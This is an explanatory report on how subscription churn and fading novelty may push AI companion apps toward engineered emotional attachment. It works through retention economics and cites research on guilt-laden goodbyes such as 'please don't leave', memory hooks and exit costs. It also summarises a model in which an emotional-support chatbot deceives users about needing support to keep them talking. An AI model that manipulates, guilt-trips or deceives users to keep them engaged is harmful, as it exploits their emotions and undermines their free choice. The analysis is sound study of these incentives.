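# How pressure to keep users pushes AI products toward emotional attachment as novelty fades

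## What novelty decay, churn and attachment mean

Many people who try an AI product enjoy it at first but stop using it within weeks, and the company loses income when they leave. Critics argue that this gives companies a reason to make users emotionally attached. A hypothetical but ordinary subscriber shows how this might happen. In her first week with an AI companion, an app that plays the part of a friend, she talks to it every evening and is delighted when it mentions her sister by name. By week four she can guess most of its replies, and she opens it only twice that week, both times out of habit. When she types a goodbye, the app replies, "please don't leave".

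Real apps produce very similar lines. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) report telling the companion app Nomi that they were about to unsubscribe and delete it. Its reply included "Wait, please don't go!" It is harder to tell whether the subscriber's boredom helps explain such a reply. Everyday words make the question less clear, because "losing interest", "leaving" and "being hooked" each cover several different things.

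### Losing interest, leaving and paying

*Novelty decay* is the drop in a product's appeal that happens only because it is no longer new. The subscriber's companion works as well in week four as in week one, but she enjoys it less. Software engineers know the pattern from testing new features. *Novelty and Primacy*, a Microsoft paper by Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), describes novelty as a desire to use new technology that tends to fade over time. It contrasts this with primacy, the opposite effect, in which people use a thing more as they get used to it. Novelty decay doesn't include a student dropping a homework helper in June because school is out, or someone leaving after a price rise, since neither has tired of the product.

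Companies mostly track users and revenue, which are easier to observe than a product's appeal. *Churn* is the share of users or subscribers who leave in a given period. If 100 people are paying on 1 March and 10 of them cancel by the end of the month, monthly churn is 10%. *Retention* is the share who are still active or paying after a given period. If 60 of January's 100 new subscribers are still paying in April, three-month retention is 60%. *Engagement* is how much a person uses the product, measured in time, sessions or messages, such as forty minutes a day.

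Engagement can fall without retention falling. The subscriber's engagement has collapsed by week four, but the company still counts her as retained because her monthly fee has gone through. She may keep paying out of *inertia*, meaning that she never gets round to cancelling.

*Lifetime value* is the total margin a company expects to earn from a customer before they leave. A subscriber who brings in $10 a month after costs and stays four months is worth $40. If the company spent $50 on advertising to win her (her *acquisition cost*), it lost $10. If she had stayed two more months, it would have made $10.

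### Attachment and the devices that trade on it

*Attachment* is an emotional bond that makes a person seek out the product and feel distress at losing it. A man is attached if he talks to his AI companion every night before sleep and grieves when an update changes its personality. An accountant who spends six hours a day working on spreadsheets in ChatGPT is highly engaged but may not be attached.

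*The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, an HBS AI Institute summary of work by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, lists four markers psychologists look for in an attachment bond. People stay close to the attachment figure, feel distress when it is unavailable, turn to it for comfort under stress, and draw enough security from it to get on with the rest of their lives. The last marker is a benefit, and De Freitas does not treat attachment as harmful in itself. He distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional form that brings anxiety and may develop when a companion responds inconsistently, for instance after an abrupt update.

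*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attachment from anthropomorphism and dependency. Anthropomorphism means attributing a mind, a body or a lasting identity to the model, and dependency means handing decisions to it or using it as a substitute for other people. A user can show any one of the three without the others.

Attachment also differs from enjoyment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure of an experience, and "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually move together, but the worry about AI companions is that a subscriber may enjoy her chats less each week and yet mind losing them more. Kirk and colleagues measure attachment mainly by *separation distress*, the sadness a user feels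 when conversations with the AI end. They use *relationship-seeking AI* to mean a model that shows personality and simulated emotion and acts as if it were building a bond with the user.

AI companions can use a user's attachment to keep her from leaving in several ways. One is a *guilt cue*, a message implying that her leaving hurts the AI or is unkind. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives the example "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." Such a line is persuasive because a companion can appear to need care as well as give it. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) traces this idea back to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. De Freitas and colleagues also describe messages that appeal to curiosity, such as the AI saying it has one more thing to tell the user before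 she goes. These may delay her just as well without playing on guilt.

A *memory hook* is stored shared history, or a promise about it, that draws a user back or makes leaving feel like a loss. In the companion app Paradot, one of Rauh and colleagues' annotators saw a notice that the character was forming memories, clicked to read them, and was shown a pitch to upgrade first. Memory is also useful. An assistant that records someone's nut allergy gives that person better recipes, and the same record makes a rival assistant less attractive.

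An *exit cost* is anything that makes leaving costly or unpleasant without making staying better. One example is leftover coins in an app's own currency, which the user cannot spend anywhere else. A guilt cue is also an exit cost, because it makes saying goodbye unpleasant without improving the next conversation.

The broadest of these terms is *dark pattern*, which Brignull coined in 2010, according to *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019). It means a design that steers users toward the company's interest at the expense of their own, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" for declining. A design can be a dark pattern even if its designer didn't intend that effect. The European Union's Digital Services Act, the starting point for *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023), covers practices that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", and Rauh and colleagues also count patterns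 regardless of intent. An auditor can therefore identify a dark pattern from its effect on users without knowing why the design is there.

### Two kinds of product and three ways to charge

A *companion app* is an AI product sold as a friend, partner or confidant; Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. A *general-purpose assistant*, such as ChatGPT, is sold as a tool for many tasks, though some people also use it for company. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) leave general-purpose models out of their critique because they regard the financial incentives behind them as markedly different. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) distinguishes companions by their purpose, describing them as "designed for attachment, not just engagement".

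*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. This is reasonable, because people do form companion-like relationships with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* notes, although the makers did not design them for that and call such use rare. Sorting products by use suits the study of harm, but to study companies' incentives, it makes more sense to sort products by how companies sell them.

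Companies earn money from these products mainly through flat subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. Subscribers pay the same fee however many messages they send. Advertising income rises with use because the company earns money when it shows an advert; the companion app HiWaifu plays a full-screen video every time the user opens a chat. In-app purchases include extra images, items for the user's character and other small things, often bought with a currency that the app sells. Many companion apps combine two or three of these methods.

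De Freitas and colleagues argue that all three reward longer use and higher lifetime value. With a flat subscription, though, the company gains when the subscriber stays another month, while the extra messages she sends in the meantime bring in no extra revenue and use computing power.

### The argument in five links

The case that churn pushes companies toward attachment is a chain of five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

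1. *The appeal of AI products fades quickly.* Usage logs bear on this, as do ratings that researchers collect repeatedly from the same people. A falling usage curve is not enough, since people also leave because of prices, rivals or finished tasks. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a cleaner test, in which one random group gets a feature now and another gets it later. In a week when both groups have it, they differ only in how long they have had it. There is a further trap: people who are still around after many sessions are probably the keenest, so their opinions say little about those who left.

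2. *The loss of users hurts revenue.* Here the evidence is subscription records and company accounts. De Freitas and colleagues describe long-run churn in companion apps as high, but high churn need not be ruinous. Bored customers who forget to cancel still pay, and under a flat fee they cost less to serve than enthusiasts do.

3. *Attachment slows the loss.* Only experiments can settle this. Attached users may well stay longer than others, but people who like a product most are likelier both to bond with it and to keep it. Random assignment to warmer and cooler versions gets round the problem, provided the researchers then check who is still using or paying weeks later. A message that holds someone for five minutes after a goodbye raises engagement, and it could even hasten the cancellation.

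4. *Attachment is cheaper to build than lasting usefulness.* The relevant figures are development budgets and test results, and companies rarely publish them. The claim is plausible. A few lines of instruction can give a model an affectionate manner, whereas making it reliably better at someone's job takes research. On the other side of the ledger are the computing costs of users who chat for hours, and the legal risk.

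5. *Companies therefore build it.* Audits can establish that a product contains guilt cues or memory hooks. The "therefore" is much harder to establish, because it concerns reasons. Evidence for it has to come from internal memos, from the tests that preceded a launch, or from testimony and documents that courts and regulators obtain.

If any link in the chain were wrong, the explanation would fail, but that wouldn't clear the companies of blame. For example, if appeal turned out to fade slowly, an app full of guilt cues would still have them, for some other reason.

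### Three explanations for the same behaviour

The five links make up one version of the view that companies engineer attachment. The Center for Humane Technology's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026), a newsletter from an advocacy group, states the strongest form of that view, that AI companies exploit people's capacity for bonding much as social media companies exploited their attention. Muldoon and Parke more carefully describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which developers can profit from prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve. They grant, though, that when users value a service, their interests partly align with the developers'.

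If companies deliberately engineer attachment, the features that encourage it should cluster where users say goodbye, reach a paywall or try to cancel, because money is at stake at those points. The features should also vary with how a company charges, and internal records should show that the company added them to retain users.

Users often describe AI companionship differently. Sara Megan Kay, who has written about her relationship with a Replika companion since 2022, told Axios that most people who choose AI companionship know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." Axios lists reasons people choose it, including that chatbots do not judge, let people rehearse social situations, and are available to older or isolated people with few alternatives.

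If demand is the main cause, we would expect people to pick the warmer setting when a company offers one, pay for memory because they like having it, and protest when a company takes the affection away. We would also expect attachment to be strongest among those who came looking for it. Demand explains warmth better than it explains guilt, since a person may want a companion that greets her fondly without wanting one that makes her feel bad about going to bed.

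On the third view, nobody needs to have planned anything. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models to win human approval in brief, isolated exchanges, and people then use those models for months. People like warmth and flattery in a single exchange, so training may favour them whether or not anyone was thinking about churn. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) say that companionship behaviours "emerge naturally" from instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests, but they infer this from finished models and did not examine the training itself. Singh and colleagues also suspect post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, but they present it as a choice each provider makes, and such a choice could be deliberate.

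If attachment is a by-product, it should turn up in general-purpose assistants and in free, downloadable models that earn no subscription income. It should appear in the middle of conversations as often as at the end, and it should vary with training but not with price.

These explanations are compatible. Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives, engagement targets, training data and a habit of serving users' immediate wishes as possible causes of the same harmful traits, and they offer each connection as a hypothesis for others to test. They illustrate the last cause with the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit.

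The causes can also follow one another in a single product. Suppose a model picks up tearful farewells from the fiction in its training data, and some users enjoy them. The company runs a test, sees that the version with the farewells keeps more subscribers, and leaves them in. An outsider can't tell from the farewells alone whether they are an accident of training or something the company decided to keep, and would need records of what the company knew and when.

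## What subscription economics predicts firms will do

A company that charges by the month needs to know what a new subscriber is worth, because that sets the most it can spend on winning her and keeping her. Suppose each subscriber brings in a margin of *m* dollars a month after costs, and a fixed share *c* of subscribers cancels at the end of every month. Every new subscriber pays once. A share 1 − *c* of them pays a second time, a share (1 − *c*)² pays a third time, and so on. Lifetime value is the sum of these payments:

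*m* + *m*(1 − *c*) + *m*(1 − *c*)² + … = *m* / *c*

A subscriber's lifetime value is the monthly margin divided by the monthly churn rate. With a margin of $10 and churn of 40%, a subscriber makes two and a half payments on average and is worth $25. With the same margin and churn of 10%, a subscriber is worth $100.

Fast churn alone does not raise the dollar reward for retention, and if anything lowers it. If each company cuts its churn by a tenth, from 40% to 36% and from 10% to 9%, the value of a subscriber rises by 11% at both. At the high-churn company that is a gain of $2.78, to $27.78. At the low-churn company it is a gain of $11.11, to $111.11, which is four times as large. The high-churn company gains less because a customer it persuades to stay this month will probably leave within the next two or three anyway.

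Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, value a subscriber in nearly the same way. They divide the price minus the computing cost by one minus a discount factor, the weight a company gives to next month's dollar compared with today's. Their main model assumes subscribers never leave, so only discounting keeps a subscriber's value finite. At the churn rates above, discounting hardly matters. A rate of 1% a month lowers the value of the $100 subscriber to about $92.

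Assuming constant churn is a bigger simplification. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied ten large American subscription services and found that most had a much larger drop in subscribers after the first month than after later ones. If half of all subscribers leave after one payment and 10% of the remainder leave each month after that, a new subscriber is worth $60. Reducing the early loss from 50% to 45% adds $5, and reducing the later churn from 10% to 9% adds $5.56. A company in this position has about as much to gain from a better first month as from a stronger bond later on.

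### Why thin margins create the pressure

If the company with 40% churn spends $24 on advertising to win each subscriber, it makes $1 on each one. Cutting churn by one-tenth, from 40% to 36%, raises that profit to $3.78, nearly four times as much. For the company with 10% churn and the same advertising bill, a one-tenth cut raises profit from $76 to $87.11, or about 15%.

The extra $2.78 is the same with or without the advertising bill, so the bill wouldn't lead a company that only compared costs with gains to pay more for it. The pressure comes from having only a dollar to spare on each subscriber. If advertising costs $2 more per subscriber, or computing costs rise by 50 cents a month, the company loses money on every new subscriber and has to stop buying them. At 36% churn, it would still make money after either increase. It could also pay up to $27.78 for a customer without losing money,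 which lets it outbid a rival that is still losing 40% of its subscribers a month.

However, the company could gain the same $2.78 by adding $1.11 to its monthly margin or by spending $2.78 less on advertising. Thin margins give it a reason to seek more money, and building attachment is one of several ways to do so. Companion apps may have fewer alternatives than most products. In an online sample of 1,989 people, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, found that interest was highest for practical uses and lowest for romance. Making the product free raised interest sharply, but by less for relational uses, a difference they attributed to stigma. If a low price is a weak way to attract people to a companion app, keeping existing users matters more.

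### A subscriber whose novelty wears off

The formula takes churn as given, but a second example shows how fading novelty might cause it. An app costs $10 a month. Its usefulness is worth a constant $6 a month to a subscriber, while its novelty is worth $10 in the first month and half as much each month after. The app is therefore worth $16 to her in month one, $11 in month two and $8.50 in month three. She subscribes for two months, gets $7 more in value than she paid, and cancels before the third.

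The company could add an exit cost, such as a guilt-laden goodbye that she would pay $2 to avoid. If she leaves only when the month's loss is bigger than the cost of leaving, as in one of Einav and colleagues' models, she stays in month three, losing $1.50, and leaves in month four, when staying would lose her $2.75. The company gains one payment, and her net gain halves to $3.50 because she loses $1.50 on the extra month and $2 on the goodbye. This rule is short-sighted because waiting doesn't make the goodbye any easier. Someone who looked ahead would leave before month three and lose only the $2.

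Alternatively, she might grow attached to the app and enjoy it. Suppose the attachment is worth $2 to her in month two and $2 more each month after that. The app is then worth $12.50 to her in month three and $13.25 in month four, so she has no reason to leave. She would also stay if the company instead made the app more useful, raising that part of its value from $6 to $10. The novelty would still fade, but the app would always be worth slightly more to her than its price.

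Attachment can also grow without giving her any pleasure. Suppose the bond only makes leaving painful, and the pain is equivalent to losing $2 in month two, $4 in month three and so on. The app's usefulness is still worth $6 every month, so she never loses more than $4 in a month. By the rule above, she never cancels.

| What the company adds | Payments in six months | Subscriber's net gain over six months |
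|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | $7.00 |
| An exit cost of $2 | 3 | $3.50 |
| Enjoyed attachment, growing by $2 a month | 6 | $25.69 |
| $4 more usefulness a month | 6 | $19.69 |
| Dread of leaving, growing by $2 a month | 6 | −$4.31 |

If three women each made six payments of $10 for an AI companion, their payment records would look the same even if one loved it, one found it useful and one couldn't face leaving it. Users can stay equally long while some are much better off than others, and a company guided only by retention has no reason to notice the difference.

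Since all three bring in the same $60, a company would choose whichever is cheapest to create. Usefulness has an advantage that the table leaves out. It makes the first month worth $20 instead of $16, which attracts more people or supports a higher price, whereas an exit cost that people see coming deters them. But attachment may cost the company nothing to create. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that a month of routine conversation, with no special emotional design, is enough to shift where people turn for support. If so, the company has to decide whether to spend money removing attachment that arose by itself, and thin margins discourage that too.

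Even the happily attached subscriber may lose her gains to a higher price. By month six the app is worth $16.31 to her, so the company could charge $16 and she would still renew. A cheaper rival helps little if she can't take the relationship with her. According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, users invest emotionally while the company controls access, memory and the model's behaviour. Copying the character's profile or the chat log to another service may not recreate the same companion.

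### Charging early and relying on inertia

A company can also make money from novelty without making it last, for example by charging before it fades. In the example with nothing added, the app is worth about $92 to the subscriber over a year, but on a monthly plan she would pay only $20. With a $90 annual plan, the company could collect nearly all of that value and still leave her $2 ahead. If she signs up during the first month and expects every month to be as good, she might accept a price of $120 and end the year $28 worse off.

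MiniMax, which makes the companion app Talkie, states in its Hong Kong listing document that members of its consumer products pay upfront and get no refunds. After a member pays for a period, only the approaching renewal gives the company a financial reason to keep them talking.

The other way is to rely on inertia, and there is good evidence of how much money is at stake. Einav and colleagues obtained transaction records from a large American payment card network, covering August 2017 to December 2021. They picked out subscribers whose cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up, because the old card had expired or gone missing. A subscriber who does nothing normally renews, but after a replacement the company's stored card details usually no longer work, so doing nothing cancels the subscription. The service itself hasn't changed, so a new card should have made little difference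 if subscribers had been making a real choice every month.

In the two months around a card's replacement, the share of original subscribers still paying fell by an average of 8 percentage points a month, compared with 2 points in other months. Einav and colleagues checked whether people had moved their spending to another card. This is unlikely, because grocery and petrol purchases on the replaced cards recovered fully.

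They then fitted two models to estimate how much inertia raises sellers' revenue. In the first, subscribers notice the charge only in some months, and cancel if they notice it and find the service isn't worth the price. In the second, they notice every month but find cancelling a bother. Compared with what the same subscribers would pay without these frictions, inattention raised revenue by 87% on average, and the bother of cancelling raised it by 120%. These estimates are the basis for the published finding that cancellation frictions "roughly double seller revenues on average". Under the inattention model, the gains varied widely, from 14% at one service to 230% at another, where affected subscribers stayed 14.2 months instead of 3.9.

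The true gain is probably smaller, because the estimates hold prices and the pool of initial subscribers fixed. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some people evidently foresee their own inertia. The estimates may also not apply well to AI companions. The data end before ChatGPT appeared, the card network did not allow the ten services to be named, and the sample excludes two services whose average subscription lasted less than six months. By the model's estimates, though, the two services in the sample whose appeal faded fastest after sign-up gained 230% and 125% from inattention, both well above average.

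Subscribers make an active decision in only an estimated 18% of months on average. If the woman in the example were that inattentive from month three on, she would make about four and a half extra payments before she noticed, compared with the one extra payment secured by the $2 exit cost. A message saying that her companion misses her might remind her that she is still paying. A company that relies on inertia should therefore leave an inactive subscriber alone, while one that relies on attachment should try to bring her back.

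### What competition does to addictive design

The analysis so far has assumed that the company has no rivals. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2023) models services that are free to use and earn money from the time people spend on them, as ad-funded services do. It defines a more addictive service as one that gives the user less total benefit for any given amount of time, but more benefit from each additional minute. She is therefore less willing to join it, but spends longer on it once she has joined. Infinite scrolling is one of the paper's examples of a feature that makes a service more addictive.

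The model has two stages. First, each platform chooses how addictive to be. The user then sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and divides her time between them. Time on a platform takes her away from other things she could be doing, and the total she can spend is capped. Each platform earns more when she spends more time on it, so it wants to be as addictive as it can without driving her away. When several platforms compete, each chooses the level of addictiveness at which she would be just as well off without it.

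In the formulas Ichihashi and Kim use for their charts, a user who spends time *a* on a platform with addictiveness *d* gets a benefit of 1 − e^−(*a* − *d*) and loses 0.5 for each unit of time. If there were a single platform with no addictiveness, she would choose to spend 0.69 units of time on it.

Suppose the user has only 0.6 units of time to spend. A single platform already gets all of it and would gain nothing by becoming addictive, so it doesn't. If a second platform arrives, each makes itself slightly harder to put down to take time from the other. Her total time cannot rise, so this competition only makes the services worse. This harms her more than having a second platform helps her.

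If she has 1 unit of time instead, a single platform raises its addictiveness until she spends all of it, rather than the 0.69 she would have chosen, and is no better off than if she had never joined. With two platforms, she can drop one and spend her time on the other, and this threat restrains both.

| Time she can spend | Addictiveness with one platform | Addictiveness with two | Her net benefit with one | Her net benefit with two |
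|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |

So competition makes services more addictive when users have little time and less addictive when they have plenty. But if addictive features are expensive enough to build, competition makes services more addictive however much time users have, because each platform spends money to take users' time from the others. In that case, all the platforms would earn more under a common limit on addictiveness.

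A platform that earns only a fixed price for joining gains nothing from extra minutes of use, and any addictive feature lowers the price people will pay. Ichihashi and Kim find that addictiveness then falls to zero. Users aren't always better off, because they now have to pay. When a user has a fixed amount of time and loses nothing by spending it, two free, mildly addictive services leave her better off than two paid ones that aren't addictive. With 0.6 units of time, the same formula gives her a payoff of 0.41 from the free pair and 0.38 from the paid pair.

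This model assumes that users pay once, when they join. With a monthly fee, the company earns nothing from extra minutes of use but still earns more when users stay for extra months, so the dread of leaving in the earlier example would still be profitable. The model also assumes that users can see how addictive a service is before they join and may stay away because of it. Someone downloading a companion app can't know how it will behave when she tries to say goodnight, so the risk of putting her off restrains the company less.

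Ichihashi and Kim also consider features that make a service both better to join and harder to stop using. For these features, competition improves quality. Affection that users want would be one such feature, so competition between companion apps to provide it would benefit users even though it increased attachment.

### How the way of charging changes the incentive

Under a flat subscription, the cost of long conversations can outweigh the benefit of lower churn, so the most profitable subscriber would be one who would hate to cancel but seldom logs on. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and chats for 20 hours, and each hour uses 10 cents of computing. Her monthly margin is $8, and at 10% monthly churn she is worth $80. If growing attachment takes her to 80 hours, the margin drops to $2, and churn would have to fall to 2.5% for her to be worth $80 again.

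Computing costs are large in practice. MiniMax reports that running its models for users made up more than 90% of its cost of sales in each year it covers. Cost of sales was 124.7% of revenue in 2023, 87.8% in 2024 and 76.7% in the first nine months of 2025. These figures cover the whole company, which also sells video tools and services to businesses, so Talkie's own margin could be quite different. De Freitas and colleagues note that sessions on many companion apps rival those on gaming platforms in length. A flat fee is least profitable when long sessions are combined with high churn, because each user is expensive to serve every month and pays for only a few months.

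Companies that charge a flat fee thus have reason to make cancelling painful but little reason to prolong conversations. They might still prolong them if they believed that a daily habit makes users less likely to cancel, or if their staff had engagement targets.

Advertising makes long conversations valuable to the company. If each hour of use brings in 15 cents of advertising and costs 10 cents to serve, a user who spends 20 hours a month on the app earns the company $1, and one who spends 80 hours earns it $4. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas describes the user's goodbye as a moment that companies earning money from engagement are tempted to exploit.

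General-purpose assistants now face this incentive too. OpenAI reported at the end of August 2026 that advertising in ChatGPT was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year (Ji, Xu and Feng, *Monetizing Intelligence*, 2026). When it launched the adverts in February, free users could turn them off by accepting fewer messages a day, which makes sense if a message without an advert only costs OpenAI money. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI after it announced the advertising tests, warned of "strong incentives to override its own rules" in an essay quoted by TIME.

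Advertising can also encourage a company to improve its product. In Ji and colleagues' model, better answers make adverts more valuable, so a company may offer useful service to people who would get none under subscriptions alone. In Zhang and colleagues' model, adverts drive users away, so the company shows one only when it would earn more immediately than an advert-free reply would bring in over time. Competition makes the company more likely to leave adverts out. In their simulations, companies that show many adverts earn more at first but lose users, and switching to advert-free replies later does not fully repair the damage.

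Neither model includes attachment, which would probably weaken these restraints. Zhang and colleagues find that companies should show more adverts to people who mind them less, and users who can't bear to leave may tolerate many. But adverts could also make attachment harder to build. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said adverts would make them less willing to use personalisation, and less personalisation leaves a companion with less shared history to draw on.

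A company that relies on in-app purchases loses money on a user who talks for hours without buying anything. It gains most by tying the relationship to something it sells, which gives it a reason to put emotional appeals next to the paywall. Selling credits in advance also means the company has been paid even if the user later loses interest.

MiniMax uses all three methods in its consumer products. In the first nine months of 2025, these products averaged 27.6 million monthly active users and had about 1.8 million paying users, so most users brought in advertising money or nothing. The company's incentives can therefore differ by user. It earns more when a free user keeps chatting, and more when a subscriber chats less but keeps paying.

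### Models of chatbots that profit from dependence

A few economists and computer scientists have begun to model emotional chatbots and AI advisers directly. *Sweet Little Lies*, a research-in-progress paper by Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), models an emotional-support chatbot that earns a reward whenever the user keeps talking. The chatbot can tell whether the user needs support, but she can't. She will talk only if she thinks she is likely enough to need it.

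Suppose one user in five needs support, and users talk to the chatbot only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that they need it. Without any message, nobody talks, because the chance is only 20%. The chatbot gets the most users to talk by telling everyone who needs support that they need it, and telling a quarter of those who are fine the same thing. Of every 100 users, the message is then true for 20 and false for 20. Each user who gets it has exactly a 50% chance of needing support, so all 40 talk.

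Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception doesn't reduce users' expected payoff, which with these numbers is 0.4 whether the chatbot deceives them or says nothing. But an honest chatbot that sent the message only to the 20 who need support would give users 0.5, so the deception does hurt them compared with honesty. Users are harder to deceive if they have some sense of how they feel. If their own impressions are right 80% of the time, the chatbot can mislead only about 6% of those who are fine.

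This model covers a single conversation, so it leaves out fading novelty and cancellations. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a longer relationship between a person and an AI adviser that is rewarded for approval in each round. The adviser can put effort into making the person more reliant, which increases its reward only later. In a worked example, this is never worthwhile in sessions of fifteen rounds but becomes worthwhile in sessions of sixteen. The paper is about reliance on advice, but a company that wants to build attachment faces the same timing problem. If most of its users leave within a few weeks, the bond may not have time to become strong enough to keep them.

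## How fast users leave AI products

Most people who pay for an AI app stop paying within a year, and they stop sooner than subscribers to other apps. The largest body of evidence comes from RevenueCat, which manages subscriptions for app developers. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that RevenueCat handles about a fifth of the world's subscription-app revenue. RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026) covers more than 115,000 apps and over a billion transactions, mostly from 2025. It counts an app as AI if a model provides the app's main value, so the category includes photo editors and writing tools as well as chatbots. About 27% of the apps meet this definition.

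For each app, RevenueCat calculated the share of paid subscriptions that renewed often enough to last a year. The table compares the median AI app with the median non-AI app.

| Plan | AI apps keep | Other apps keep | AI apps keep fewer by | AI apps lose more by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 21.1% | 30.7% | 31% | 14% |
| Monthly | 6.1% | 9.5% | 36% | 4% |
| Weekly | 1.2% | 1.7% | 29% | 0.5% |

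On annual plans, AI apps lose 78.9% of their subscriptions and other apps lose 69.3%, so AI apps lose 14% more. RevenueCat's headline claim that AI apps "churn 30% faster" fits the share kept, since 21.1% is 31% less than 30.7%, but churn means the share who leave. On monthly plans, AI apps lose only 4% more, because both kinds of app lose over nine-tenths within a year. If monthly subscribers left at a steady rate, churn would be about 21% a month at AI apps and 18% at the others. The weekly figures are unreliable because RevenueCat gives them as 2.5% and 3.4% elsewhere in the same report.

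RevenueCat sells tools for tracking churn, so it gains when developers worry about churn, but it publishes the figures readers need to check its headline claim. A bigger problem is that AI apps differ from other apps in more than their use of AI. They are concentrated in photo and video and probably charge more. Price alone could account for a gap of this size, since across all apps the median cheap annual plan keeps 36% of its subscriptions and the median expensive one keeps 23%.

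Despite losing subscribers, AI apps earn more from each paying customer, with a median of $30.16 in the first year against $21.37 for other apps, or 41% more. An app that loses subscribers quickly can still earn more per subscriber than other apps if it charges enough at the start. RevenueCat calls this first-year revenue lifetime value, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the models.

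### Where weak AI apps lose their subscribers

In August 2026 RevenueCat published an analysis of more than 50 million paid subscriptions to 3,519 AI apps, counting iOS and Android versions separately. The subscriptions began between July 2024 and June 2025, and RevenueCat followed each one for a year. It ranked the apps by retention, comparing only plans of the same length (weekly, monthly or annual). The median app in the top 30% kept 13.9% of its subscriptions, and the median app in the bottom 30% kept 1.4%.

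The top group's annual plans kept 30.7% of subscribers, the same as the median for apps without AI. RevenueCat takes this as a sign that AI apps can retain people as well as any other app. Some can, but this compares the best AI apps with typical apps without AI. An app in the middle of the top 30% does better than about 85% of all AI apps.

On monthly plans, 57.9% of subscriptions in the top group renewed the first time, compared with 30.2% in the bottom group. By the third renewal the rates were much closer, at 79.5% and 68.5%. RevenueCat concludes that the gap arises mostly at the first renewal, which is certainly the largest single step. The later steps add up, though. Over the full year the top group kept 10.9% of monthly subscriptions and the bottom group 1.6%. If the weak apps had matched the strong ones at the first renewal and then carried on losing people as they did, they would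 have kept only about 3%. (Medians don't multiply exactly, so this is a rough estimate.)

Apps that retained users well were more often in utilities and education, while those that retained them poorly were more often in photo, video and entertainment. The weak retainers also tended to be more expensive and were more likely to sell weekly plans. They were 23.7 percentage points more likely to have no free trial and 20.2 points more likely to have launched in 2024 or later. Most of these patterns held when RevenueCat repeated the comparison within each of the six largest categories, except in health and fitness.

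A new app that charges a high weekly price from the first day looks like a business built to collect money before interest fades, and RevenueCat interprets the pattern similarly. The pattern fits a strategy of charging early better than one of building attachment, because a company that expected to earn its money as users slowly grew attached would have little reason to deter new users with a high price and no trial.

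The missing trials may have more innocent explanations. Every image or reply costs an AI company money, so a free week is expensive to offer. Trials also let people who dislike an app leave before they count as subscribers, whereas without a trial they have already paid and count as losses when they cancel. Two equally disappointing apps could therefore have quite different retention just because one offers a trial.

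The study also doesn't rule out attachment among the apps that retain subscribers best. RevenueCat has no separate category for companion apps and did not measure how subscribers felt. The top group leans towards utilities and education, which suggests that usefulness or habit keeps many people paying, but it could also include a few companion apps with devoted users that the data doesn't identify.

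RevenueCat suggests that developers offer outputs that improve as the model learns about the subscriber, a history or library that grows over time, and reminders. It also points them to guidance on how emotional value can strengthen retention. A growing library of projects is useful to its owner but can also act as a memory hook, so a developer worried about churn could end up building such a hook by following ordinary business advice.

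### General-purpose assistants

The best-known AI assistants keep far more of their paying customers than the median AI app does. In *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) reports that 68% of ChatGPT's paying users and 57% of Gemini's were still there in month 12. These figures aren't strictly comparable with RevenueCat's, because a16z counts users and RevenueCat counts subscriptions. But the gap between 68% and RevenueCat's 6.1% is too large for that difference to explain easily, so AI products don't inevitably lose users quickly.

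Churn is much higher in figures that include free users. Apptopia, which sells estimates of app use to investors, measures churn as the share of an app's users who leave within 30 days. Its *Character.AI and ChatGPT are taking share of screen* (2025) reports that churn at Microsoft's Copilot had risen above 50% by June 2025, and that people who opened the app spent about four minutes a day in it. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports Apptopia's estimates for the second half of 2025, when churn fell from 55% to 46% at Claude and rose from 47% to 52% at the search assistant Perplexity.

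Among the 10% of Claude users who spent the most time in the app, churn fell from 38% to 20% and daily use rose from 39 to 186 minutes. Blacker credits new features such as better coding. The estimates can't confirm this, since Claude may also have attracted a different kind of user, but fading novelty would have raised churn and reduced daily use.

The investors Rodriguez and Immerman (2025) argue in *Retention Is All You Need* that AI products attract "AI tourists", who sign up, look around and leave within a couple of months. They found that losses tend to level off after about the third month, so they suggest dividing what remains in month 12 by what remained in month 3. If a company starts with 100 subscribers paying the same price and has 40 in month 3 and 36 in month 12, its one-year retention is 36%, but 90% on the new measure.

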